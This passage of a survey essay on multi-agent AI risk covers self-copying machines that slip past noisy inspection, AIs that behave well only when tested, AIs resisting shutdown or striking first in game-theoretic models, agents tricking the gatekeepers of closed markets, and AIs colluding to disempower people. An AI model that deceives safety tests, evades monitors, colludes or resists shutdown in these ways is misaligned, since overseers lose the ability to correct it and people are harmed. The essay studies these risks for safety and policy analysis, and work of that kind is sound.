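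A machine with *h* slightly above 1 therefore gives itself away only when its reading exceeds 1 + *a*. Ely and Szentes make the punishment as harsh as possible by supposing that all of its copies are lost whenever this happens. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is no more than *x*. The machine escapes with probability *G*(1 + *a* − *h*), so it is sure to outgrow the normal machines if

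*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) > 1

At *h* = 1, the left side is exactly 1, because the error never exceeds *a*. The slope of the left side is

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *g* is the probability density of the error. Ely and Szentes assume that *g* is continuous, so very large errors are very rare and *g* falls to zero at the edge of the range. As *h* approaches 1, the first term therefore approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. The slope is positive, and a machine with *h* just above 1 will spread. Halving the deviation halves its advantage in copying, but cuts the risk of detection by more than half.

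By Theorem 3, the only stable equilibrium is again the one where people consume nothing, however small *a* is. The theorem doesn't cover how long the decline would take. Suppose the error has a triangular density that peaks at zero, and *a* = 0.1. A machine with *h* = 1.01 makes 1% more copies and gets caught 0.5% of the time, so it gains about 0.5% a period and needs about 930 periods to go from a 1% share to half. If the inspection is ten times as accurate, with *a* = 0.01, a machine can gain at most about 0.005% a period under the same harsh punishment. It would need about 92,000 periods, which might be long enough for people to notice that consumption was falling.

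The result also depends on the shape of the noise. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with *h* = 1.01 would get caught 5% of the time, leave about 0.96 copies per period and die out. The proof fails in that case because *g* doesn't fall to zero at the edge. Buyers might also do better if they paid less for any suspiciously high reading instead of ignoring all readings that a normal machine could have produced.

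It also matters that nobody in the model can rewrite the software or go back to an older version, and that the machines copy themselves without human approval. On the other hand, the machines never resist or pretend, and firms decide how much electricity each one gets, which Ely and Szentes regard as the best case for humans. In the final equilibrium, electricity and machines are both free and there is nothing to consume. People would lose nothing by turning off the power and starting again, but the model has no government that could organise this.

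No booking agent builds its own successors like this. The closest everyday equivalent would be an agent that spent part of its user's money to recruit new users. Ely and Szentes also have in mind AI that trains AI, where a small bias in one model could pass to the next.

### Which values lose

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", that good values might lose even if developers could give an AI any goal they liked at no extra cost. He distinguishes the people or machines that do a job from the values that direct it. For example, a security guard who protects a couple's children is serving the parents' values. AIs could likewise replace human workers and still serve human values, so losing our jobs wouldn't necessarily mean that good values had lost.

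Carlsmith also sets aside competition that leaves everybody worse off, such as an arms race. All sides would prefer to stop, so they can at least try to reach an agreement. He worries more about agents he calls "locusts", which want to grow and consume resources as ends in themselves. An AI that wants paperclips would rather not waste the metal, but a locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and nobody could persuade it that the waste was a loss.

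Christiano's idea of copying the other side's strategy fails here, because a good agent that copied a locust would destroy what it wanted to keep. Carlsmith also lists milder disadvantages. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, even when their rivals are willing to. They may have fragile humans to protect, spend money making sure their successors share their values, or stop to think about whether a profitable plan would cause suffering.

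An audience member objected that markets usually reward sellers for giving people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve people's preferences in proportion to how much money they have to spend. That works well for humans while humans have the money. If most of it belonged to AIs that wanted staples, the market would efficiently supply staples.

Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick whichever imaginary rival would do best against good values. Real competition might never produce a locust. One online commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, in which case locusts would do much less damage. Carlsmith also thinks a world of locusts might contain some good things, since they would have to be intelligent and might be conscious.

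His remedy is to stop people from creating such agents, or to keep the agents from growing powerful, but he finds this frightening too. An authority strong enough to do it could become tyrannical, or end growth and experiment. He still thinks the best futures would need considerable restraint on competition.

### How competition can produce cooperation

Beren Millidge is more hopeful about the same process. In a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025, he accepted that trillions of AIs might compete fiercely for resources but doubted that this would make them all alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet they come in many species. Biologists call the mechanism frequency-dependent selection: when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks.

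Human values also evolved through competition. Affection helps us keep allies, anger makes us punish cheats, and envy makes us resist anyone who gets too powerful. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so selection can favour kindness without anyone planning it. Other animals have similar drives, and Millidge suggests that societies of AIs might develop them too.

He names six conditions for this. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and a reason to guard against cheating. They must remember how others have behaved and be able to communicate. Their computing power must also be limited. A rule such as "thou shalt not steal" saves us from calculating whether each theft would benefit us, and an AI that could always do the calculation might not need the rule.

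AIs might meet some of these conditions better than we do. They could remember every past deal and perhaps read each other's code, which would make cheating much harder. That would bring them closer to Ely and Szentes's first case, where buyers can read *h*, though by Theorem 3 even a little noise could allow small deviations. AIs seem less likely to meet other conditions, because one AI might become far stronger than the rest, and two AIs that each want a single thing have less to trade than two people with many wants.

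AIs might also stop being separate agents. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because rulers had to rely on generals who might want to replace them, but an AI could send a copy of itself instead. Millidge imagines AIs merging into much larger minds, and possibly into one. He hopes a merged mind would need values broad enough for others to agree to join it, though he calls this part of the talk speculative.

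Millidge has a good answer to the fear that competition would destroy all variety and cooperation, but he is less convincing on whether the cooperation would include humans. Hendrycks already accepts that AIs may cooperate with each other, and competition produced lions that kill their rivals' cubs as well as human affection. If cooperation needs roughly equal power, humans might be the first to be excluded.

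He says he doesn't have good answers, but he proposes connecting human brains directly to AIs, so that we can take part in their society, and aligning as many AIs as possible from the start. The aligned majority would then have strong reasons to band together against an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

### Whether developers are more like breeders

Developers and customers choose which AIs to copy, and unlike nature, they can look ahead. The main published criticism of Hendrycks starts from this difference. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) agree that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare it to the domestication of animals. Breeders can select for docility and obedience, and even ruthless competition among AI companies need not favour selfish machines if customers want obedient ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, a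 forum post about the paper, Boudry writes that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is.

Dogs are one example. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that breeders have selected against aggression for thousands of years by putting down dogs that attack people, or at least not letting them breed. As a result, most breeds are friendly. Pit bulls and rottweilers are exceptions because some breeders wanted aggressive dogs.

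Hendrycks anticipated the comparison. He argues that a developer may in theory be free to choose a safer AI, but will lose customers if that AI performs worse. He therefore counts developers' efforts to make their AIs more competitive as part of natural selection, and says nearly all commercial AI development works this way.

Price's equation applies whether nature or people do the selecting, so human choice matters only if it changes which agents leave more copies. For many traits it clearly does. Few people would knowingly keep an assistant that stole from them, so selection by customers should work strongly against theft from users. A developer who disliked the result could also go back to an earlier version, which is easier with software than in animal breeding.

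Customers have less reason to protect other people than to protect themselves. The agent that held four hotel rooms was obedient, and its user was probably delighted. Selecting agents for loyalty could therefore produce more that serve their users at other people's expense. Those other people would have to do some of the selecting, through laws, lawsuits or refusals to deal with such agents. Amazon and JPMorgan Chase already turn some agents away, though mainly to protect themselves and their own customers.

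Developers, like breeders, also have to judge by what they can see. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for saving a child from the Seine. It went on saving children and getting steaks until people found that it was pushing the children in. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. An AI that recognised a safety test could likewise behave well only during the test, and a developer selecting for good results would then be selecting for deception. Ely and Szentes use a model to make a similar point about errors too small for a buyer to tell from noise.

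So breeding should work best against harms that are obvious and fall on the customer. It gives much weaker protection against harms that are hidden or fall on strangers, and none if AIs start to copy themselves without human permission. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if superintelligent AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

Boudry still thinks this is avoidable, but he takes the evolutionary argument more seriously than the better-known argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent machine a reason to preserve itself and seek power. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that the better-known argument rests on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are related, whereas Darwinian selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in computers as in living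 things.

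## The view that rules matter more than motives

Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers would rather make AI agents safer through laws and markets than by trying to improve the agents' characters. They want to make harm unprofitable, so that even a thoroughly selfish agent does best by serving people.

### The baker and his customers

Adam Smith made the classic case for this view in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The baker feeds us because he wants our money, so he doesn't have to love us. If his bread is bad or too expensive, we can go to another baker.

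Economists later proved a version of this, the First Welfare Theorem, which is the result mentioned earlier that competitive markets are Pareto efficient. Besides honest delivery and no uncompensated harm to outsiders, the theorem requires that no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices and that buyers know what they are getting. Each person must also choose what they like best from what they can afford, and must always want a little more of something.

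The proof is short if people only swap goods that already exist. Suppose that after all the trading, a different division of the same goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought them already. Everybody else's new goods must cost at least as much as they had to spend, or they could have bought those goods and had money left for more. The new shares would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

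The proof assumes that Ann does her own shopping or has an agent that buys exactly what she would. Since nobody can specify an agent's goals completely, Hadfield and Koh expect there will always be some gap between what people want and what their agents buy. Ann may get the wrong things, as if she had made a mistake herself. Prices may also stop reflecting what people want, which affects even those who do their own shopping.

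Suppose all the travellers' agents in the seaside town overrate a sea view by £20. Rooms with a view will cost more, and hotel owners will spend money on balconies that their guests don't much want. Independent mistakes that averaged zero would cancel out in a large market. But many agents are copies of the same model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Somebody could also manipulate them all into erring in the same direction.

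Sellers' agents can break the condition about prices. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and similar evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to use such software in 2017. One explanation is that the programs stop experimenting before they find that undercutting is profitable. In bargaining, an owner can often get a better deal by sending an agent that puts little weight on reaching one, but if both sides do this, they may not reach a deal at all.

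On the other hand, agents can easily compare hundreds of prices, which brings real markets closer to the theorem. In a model Hadfield and Koh describe, agents' mistakes lower prices so much that shoppers gain on balance. But in Ely and Szentes's model, buyers who can't see inside the machines end up with nothing.

### From a standoff to trade

Unlike Smith's baker, who owns his shop and can sue a customer who doesn't pay, AI agents own nothing and can't sue anyone. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes a catastrophic conflict with humans more likely. They consider an AI that has somewhat different goals from ours, can plan, and is at least moderately powerful. Its developer will want to switch it off or retrain it, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%.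 Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people another reason to switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game that people and the AI play once. Attacking means destroying the other side or permanently removing its power. Each pair of numbers gives the payoff to people, then the payoff to the AI.

| Before rights | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
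|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the AI does, people do better by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

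Two obvious legal remedies fail in this model. Threatening to punish an AI for attacking adds little, because the AI already expects people to switch it off. A law against switching off AIs isn't credible, because people might drop it once AIs became more capable. Such a law also helps one side roughly as much as it hurts the other, so even if everyone believed in it, it would keep the peace only for some values of the payoffs.

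Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A contract not to destroy each other could not be enforced, because nobody would be left to sue. But people and AIs could make billions of ordinary bargains. For example, people might give an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Both sides would gain from these bargains, and a war would end them.

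Suppose, as an illustration not in Salib and Goldstein, that each year of trade is worth 500 to each side, and that each side values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now. All the years of trade together are then worth 500 / (1 − 0.9) = 5,000 to each side. An attack by either side ends the trade, so trade raises the payoffs only if both sides stay peaceful.

| After rights | AI attacks | AI trades |
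|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People trade | 0, 5,000 | 8,000, 8,000 |

Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful partner, because 8,000 is more than 5,000. Trade worth less than 2,000 wouldn't have removed the incentive to attack. But war is still an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. Trading has the higher expected payoff if each side thinks the other has less than a 75% chance of attacking. If trade were worth only 2,500, that limit would fall to about 33%, so a moderately suspicious side might still strike first.

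Salib and Goldstein accept that rights are "not a panacea", but see them as a foundation for legal duties, because a court can fine an AI that owns something. Software may also be able to escape the dilemma in a way that people can't. Hadfield and Koh cite Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 result that two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once, for example if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. That might help AIs trust each other, but it wouldn't help them trust humans.

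*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computers they need to exist. It argues that AIs would keep the bargain partly because the same rights would protect them from each other. But AIs could respect each other's rights while together ignoring ours.

If an AI owned its computers and nobody could ever take them away, it might be illegal to switch it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds by comparing AI rights to human rights, which courts balance against other people's rights and can restrict after a fair procedure. An AI would have a right to a hearing, but people could still switch it off. This would reassure a well-behaved AI more than one that expected to lose, which would still have the same reason to strike first. People would also have to hold the hearing before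 a dangerous AI could do much damage.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

Peace through trade requires people to have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think that people could have something to offer for longer than many expect, even if AIs become better than them at every job, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either doing £1,000 worth of research or inspecting a hotel room, while a person will inspect the room for £20. The AI gains by paying the person and carrying on with its research, even if it would have done the inspection better.

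*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much gloomier result from a model of how money circulates. Each trader spends fixed shares of its money on the others and on itself, and spending on itself means doing the work itself and keeping the money. The total amount of money never changes, and traders care only about their long-run average benefit.

Suppose Ann spends a share *p* of her money on an AI's services, and the AI spends a share *q* of its money on hers. In the long run, Ann holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. If a dollar brings her a benefit of *a* when she spends it on herself and *b* when she spends it on the AI, her benefit per round is

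*q*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*] / (*p* + *q*)

If Ann and the AI both spend everything on each other, Ann has half the money and gets *b*/2. If she stops buying while the AI carries on, she ends up with all the money and gets *a*. So she will keep buying only if *b* is at least 2*a*, and the AI reasons in the same way. Trade can occur in equilibrium only if each side can at least double its benefit per dollar by trading. Even then, no trade is also an equilibrium, because neither wants to be the only one spending.

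A trader's best choice also depends on how sellers spend the money it pays them. In an example with three traders, A gets 9.8 units of benefit for each dollar it spends on B's services and only 1 for each dollar it spends on C's. A still does best to buy only from C, because C spends half its money on A's services and B spends only 1% of its money on them.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two people. Every buyer, human or AI, gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs therefore never buy from people, and money people spend on the AIs never comes back to them. People would eventually run out of money if they kept buying from the AIs, so in equilibrium they trade only with each other and get no benefit from the AIs.

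This result depends on the assumption that a dollar always buys the same benefit from the same seller, so people can't win business by cutting their prices. If an AI gets 10 units of benefit per dollar from another AI and 1 from a person, the person could win the order by cutting the price by a little more than 90%. Some of the money would then return to people, who could afford to buy from AIs again. Cai and colleagues also leave out different kinds of goods, a growing money supply and any preference for earlier benefits, all of which they want to study next. A patient who needs a cure this year, for example, might reasonably buy it even if it left her permanently poorer.

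Lower prices may not be enough, though. Comparative advantage gives people something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee they will earn enough to buy food, especially if AIs bid for the same land and electricity. The peace in the trading game above would fail when people most needed it, because the AI would again gain by attacking once the trade was worth less than 2,000 to it.

### Whether selfish agents would keep the rules

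Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that conflict comes from social structure, not from differing preferences. Neighbours who want the same strip of garden usually go to court rather than fight, because court is cheaper and safer. If Barnett is right, an AI doesn't need to share our values any more than a neighbour does, as long as it has peaceful ways to get what it wants.

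Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that human honesty depends on instincts that AIs may lack. Many people would feel bad about keeping a lost wallet even if nobody had seen them pick it up. An agent without such feelings would keep the wallet whenever the expected penalty was too small to deter it.

Take the agent that advertises a flat that doesn't exist. Suppose it keeps a £400 deposit if it escapes and loses *F* pounds if somebody catches it, which happens with probability *p*. The fraud doesn't pay if

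*pF* > (1 − *p*) × 400

A conscience works however low the chance of getting caught is, but a penalty has to be larger when that chance is lower. If the chance is one in two, any penalty above £400 is enough. If it is one in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than £39,600, which won't work if the agent and its owner don't have that much to lose.

People run companies, and an employee can refuse to commit a crime or can report it. So companies are not a clear counterexample to Byrnes's view, even though a company has no conscience and most companies obey the law most of the time. A company, court or police force staffed entirely by AI agents might not have this protection. If Byrnes is right, rules could still restrain selfish AIs, but the authorities would have to catch many more offences than they do among humans, or punish offences much more heavily.

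### Designs for a market of selfish agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed rules of this kind in two papers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025) describes special markets for agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) argues that AI with the full range of human abilities might first appear as a network of specialised agents that hire each other. One might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Overseers can watch what passes between the agents and decide what to allow, even if they don't understand how each agent thinks.

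**Auctions with equal budgets.** In September, Tomašev and colleagues borrowed an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user gets the same amount of a special currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. The outcome counts as fair if nobody would rather have somebody else's purchases and leftover currency. A selfish agent would have to pay for everything it took. If holding a room cost 30 tokens and each traveller had 100, the agent that held four rooms could hold only three, leaving it 10 tokens for everything else.

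The auction would be less fair if some agents were better at bidding, and it would ignore people without an agent. A cheat could also invent extra users and collect their budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking that each user is a real and unique person, for example with an iris scan or by having already verified people vouch for them.

In December, Tomašev and colleagues added taxes on harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the redundant text would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. A selfish agent would then have a reason to add only what was useful. But someone has to work out how much harm each action does, and duplicates are sometimes worth having.

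Agents could instead earn currency for progress towards a public mission, such as reducing plastic pollution. A selfish agent would then clean up the sea out of self-interest, just as Smith's baker makes bread. But it would try to maximise whatever earned it currency. If it were paid for each tonne of plastic it collected, it might arrange for somebody to dump more. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents may deceive people to get a reward. They also cite critics of mission-based policies in human economies, who complain that governments oversimplify problems, favour particular firms and overlook side effects. A mission to protect the environment might, for instance, hold back growth in poorer countries.

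**Identity and reputation.** Brin wanted AIs to carry something like a driving licence. Similarly, the December proposal would give every agent, including any created by another agent, an unforgeable ID linked to a legal owner. A marketplace could also sign a digital certificate of an agent's completed deals, which other buyers could check. Before an important job, an agent would deposit a stake and lose it if caught cheating. In the example of the fake flat, a £40,000 stake would make fraud unprofitable even if the chance of getting caught was one in a hundred. However, few honest landlords could afford to deposit £40,000 to let a flat for a weekend.

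An ID does little good unless somebody is held responsible for what the agent does. Hadfield and Koh note that the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may not foresee the harm it causes. The alternative is to let agents own assets in their own names, so that their victims can sue them. Reputation can also fail, because an agent may be able to erase or falsify its record. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived traders can do this.

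Reputation also has to reward safe agents enough to cover their safety costs, or reckless agents will undercut them. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore let customers see exactly which agents are safe, so that safe agents can charge more. That is a demanding requirement, given what happened under almost perfect inspection in Ely and Szentes's model.

To audit agents, the system would record their actions in a log that nobody could alter. AI overseers would look for signs of fraud, automated judges could freeze suspicious payments, and human experts would handle the hardest cases. This makes cheating more likely to be caught, so smaller penalties are enough to deter it. But a selfish agent would learn to stay just inside the limits, as a tax dodger might keep each payment below the amount that triggers a report. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep some tests secret and change them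 over time. They also point out that agents can collude without exchanging messages, so overseers have to look for suspicious patterns in prices and behaviour as well as in conversations. The AI overseers also need protection from manipulation, as do the people above them, who might be overwhelmed by too much information.

Agents could trade in a partly closed economy, a separate market with a few controlled connections to the outside world. They would get information only from approved sources, and a person would check any payment, message or code before it left. A selfish agent would gain little from fraud if it couldn't take the proceeds out. Automatic controls could slow or stop trading if it became dangerously fast. In September, Tomašev and colleagues suggested starting with small trials, such as running a university's electricity supply or sharing out water among farms.

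The December paper describes a "leakage problem" with this. A fully sealed market would be useless, but each gate that lets useful work out could also let harm out. A capable agent might trick the people checking what leaves, and thorough checks might make the market too slow to compete with one without gates. The trials might also teach us little about how selfish agents would behave where there was more to steal.

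All of these designs need somebody to run the registers, tests and gates. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the bodies that do this and switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. Their own proposal also does not rely on rules alone. Before an agent could enter their market, its developer would have to align it and make sure that authorised overseers could shut it down.

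## The view that many AIs are no safer than one

The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would admit only agents that their developers had aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that no developer yet knows how to align a powerful AI. They therefore expect many powerful AIs to be as deadly as one. Others doubt that having many AIs would make us safer because the AIs might make deals with each other that harm us, or because agents that each serve their own user could still produce a result nobody wants.

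### A thousand strange goals

On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if there are lots of different AIs?* that a thousand AIs won't help us if they all care about slightly different strange things. For people to survive in the long run, they say, at least some of the AIs must want flourishing people to exist. A young AI's assurance that it wants this isn't enough. Keeping people healthy and free has to be the most efficient way for that AI and its successors to get what they want.

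People who hold this view accept that having many AIs would help if some of them were good. If one in ten were, the good ones might strike a deal that gave people a tenth of the universe. But they think a good AI is such a narrow target that developers are nowhere near able to hit it even 10% of the time.

Suppose each AI has a probability *p* of being good, all of them end up equally strong, and they divide the universe peacefully. On average, the good AIs get a share *p* of it, however many AIs there are. If *p* is 10%, a single AI has a 10% chance of giving people everything and a 90% chance of giving them nothing. A thousand independent AIs would almost certainly give them between 7% and 13%. The thousand AIs are a much better bet, since even 7% of the universe is far more than we have now. But if *p* is one in a million, the chance that even one of a thousand AIs is good is only about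 0.1%.

Whether *p* is that small depends on how training works. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until it behaves as they want, without writing down its goals. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, AIs with very different goals must be able to behave equally well in training, so that developers can learn little about an AI's goals from its good behaviour. An AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way must also be little better for us than one that doesn't care at all. And different developers' attempts must tend to fail together. If each of a thousand attempts had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, there would be a 63% chance of at least one good AI.

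Attempts would quite plausibly fail together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers often rely on the same tools and processes, which makes their AIs more likely to share faults. These shared faults could be hard to notice. According to Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*, when every agent confidently makes the same mistake, they appear to have checked each other's work and agreed.

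Critics of this view have a stronger argument when the AIs are partly aligned. In a debate on LessWrong, one commenter found it hard to imagine that none of twenty different AIs would be even partly aligned. Suppose two AIs both want to keep people alive, but one wants to abolish pleasure and the other wants to give people much more of it. They would naturally compromise by keeping people alive and leaving their pleasure alone, which is better than what either AI wanted. This works if the AIs have different faults, but a fault they all shared would survive any compromise.

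LeCun and Boudry would reject an earlier step in the argument, because neither accepts that an odd goal alone will make an AI seek power. Nobody can yet settle the matter by measuring *p*, because developers can observe an AI's behavior but can't reliably read its goals.

### A bargain at people's expense

Byrnes thinks that selfish AIs with no concern for people could all gain by agreeing to kill us, divide what we own and scrap the rules on air pollution. He sees no comparable deal among companies or governments, however ruthless, because the people who run them need breathable air too.

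Suppose people own 40 units of resources and ten AIs own six each. If the AIs take everything people own, each gains four units, so attacking is worthwhile if each AI loses less than that in the process. Those losses would include any trade with people that the AIs gave up, which is why Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights for AIs would keep the peace.

The AIs might then fight over the spoils. The commenter who expected some AIs to be partly aligned argued that AIs with different plans for the universe would be allies only until one could overpower the rest, and that they had no more reason to side with each other than with us. Another commenter replied that they could cooperate without being natural allies, because two AIs that people might switch off would both prefer to get rid of the people and toss a coin for the universe. This reply assumes that people are a more urgent threat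 to each AI than the other AI is. An AI that expected to lose to its partner might do better to warn us.

AIs would also have little reason to attack until they had a good chance of succeeding, so years of peace might be little evidence of what they would do later. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world that is mostly fine until an ordinary day when AIs acting together become capable of excluding humanity.

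### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that people can prevent such bargains. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates an argument he says he had developed by around 1990. He would divide a large task among several AI systems instead of giving it all to one superintelligent AI. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor the work. Any honest critic could expose a bad plan, so a deception would fail unless all the critics joined in.

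Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely and watch each other over many rounds, especially if a plot can succeed without all of them. Drexler would therefore use many AIs with different training and opposing aims, restrict what they can tell each other, give each one only the information its job requires, and clear its memory between tasks. He says developers have practical reasons to do most of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

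An example, not Drexler's, shows why the number of AIs matters. Suppose a plot fails if anyone reports it. An AI gets a payoff of 10 if the plot succeeds, 0 if another AI reports it, and 4 if it reports the plot itself. It will keep quiet only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will. Suppose each of the others has an independent 5% chance of reporting the plot. In a group of ten, the other nine all keep quiet with probability 0.95^9, or 63%, so the AI keeps quiet too. In a group of twenty, the probability falls to 38%, so it reports the plot.

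But if the twenty AIs are copies of one model, each may reason that the others will do whatever it does. An AI that reasons this way will keep quiet however large the group is. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists recommend this reasoning for agents that are similar enough. The example also works only if people are strong enough to reward the informer and switch off the plotters, and they might not be strong enough after that Tuesday.

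When Drexler presented the argument on LessWrong, Yudkowsky replied that if twenty AIs much smarter than us could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to think we could prevent it. He argued that they could predict each other's decisions far better than we could predict any of them, and might think of a strategy we hadn't thought of. Drexler answered that vague appeals to intelligence were not enough to dismiss a promising approach. He has also said that his argument doesn't assume any limit on how intelligent the AIs are.

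They are partly arguing about different claims. Drexler says that some arrangements of AIs would prevent collusion, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks collusion is inevitable, but he does not predict which arrangements we will get. An open market contains plenty of AIs, but many of them run on the same few models, and they can talk over the internet and deal with each other repeatedly. Hammond and colleagues report that researchers have already caught AI systems colluding in some settings.

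Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect us from stronger ones that somebody else built six months later. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to design and build defences in advance, so that the stronger AIs could achieve little, whatever they planned. His scheme therefore requires careful developers to have capable AIs before others do, and enough time to build the defences.

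### When every agent does its job

Even perfectly aligned agents could cause trouble if the people they served had conflicting interests. Hammond and colleagues give an example very similar to the agent that held four hotel rooms: an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They divide such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they say require drivers to pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This was a small test of models that are now old, and Hammond and colleagues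 expect such failures to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating.

They are less optimistic about conflict, by which they mean any case where agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Overfishing is a typical example. Making agents more capable won't necessarily help, because they may also get better at taking fish before the others do.

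Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody outside the group. At the German petrol stations mentioned earlier, pricing software raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed with each other. This presumably benefited the stations' owners and harmed their customers.

Agents can also do damage that nobody profits from. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Several AI models that are safe separately may also be dangerous together, for instance if each carries out one innocent-looking step of a cyberattack. Developers who test one model at a time would miss this danger.

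### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that failures like these could end in human extinction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several stories in which no single person or AI is to blame. "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many parties.

In the first story, software firms sell an assistant that studies a company's accounts and messages and recommends business decisions. Managers discover that the assistant can direct staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to almost every industry and replaces even some chief executives. The most automated companies can make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with each other. Together they supply materials, buildings, power and robot-made goods, and soon they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this group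 a "production web". One of the companies develops an AI engineer that improves the AI managers. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced most of the group's human workers, who get generous retirement packages.

For a while, people do well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without records to follow. Nobody can bring a good legal case against the companies, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are delighted. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and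 oxygen, which machines need much less than people do, and people die out.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. All the versions end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down or aligning one company might not stop the process. He wants AIs that strongly object to pushing people aside, but he also wants less competitive pressure on companies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him develop the idea, would look at the structure of the whole market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, rather than at particular firms.

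### Whether this is just misalignment

Christiano objected that the companies in the story sounded misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI manager that really served its shareholders would tell the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as other AIs did to secure electricity. Competition might force companies to invest heavily, but it wouldn't determine what they eventually did with the proceeds, and Christiano thought that looking after people would cost very little.

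Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. An AI manager might be almost perfectly aligned, but its board would have told it to act quickly and stop asking permission, because rival boards had done the same. Every board would prefer everyone to slow down, but they would fail to agree on it. Small faults could then compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He agreed that looking after people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on.

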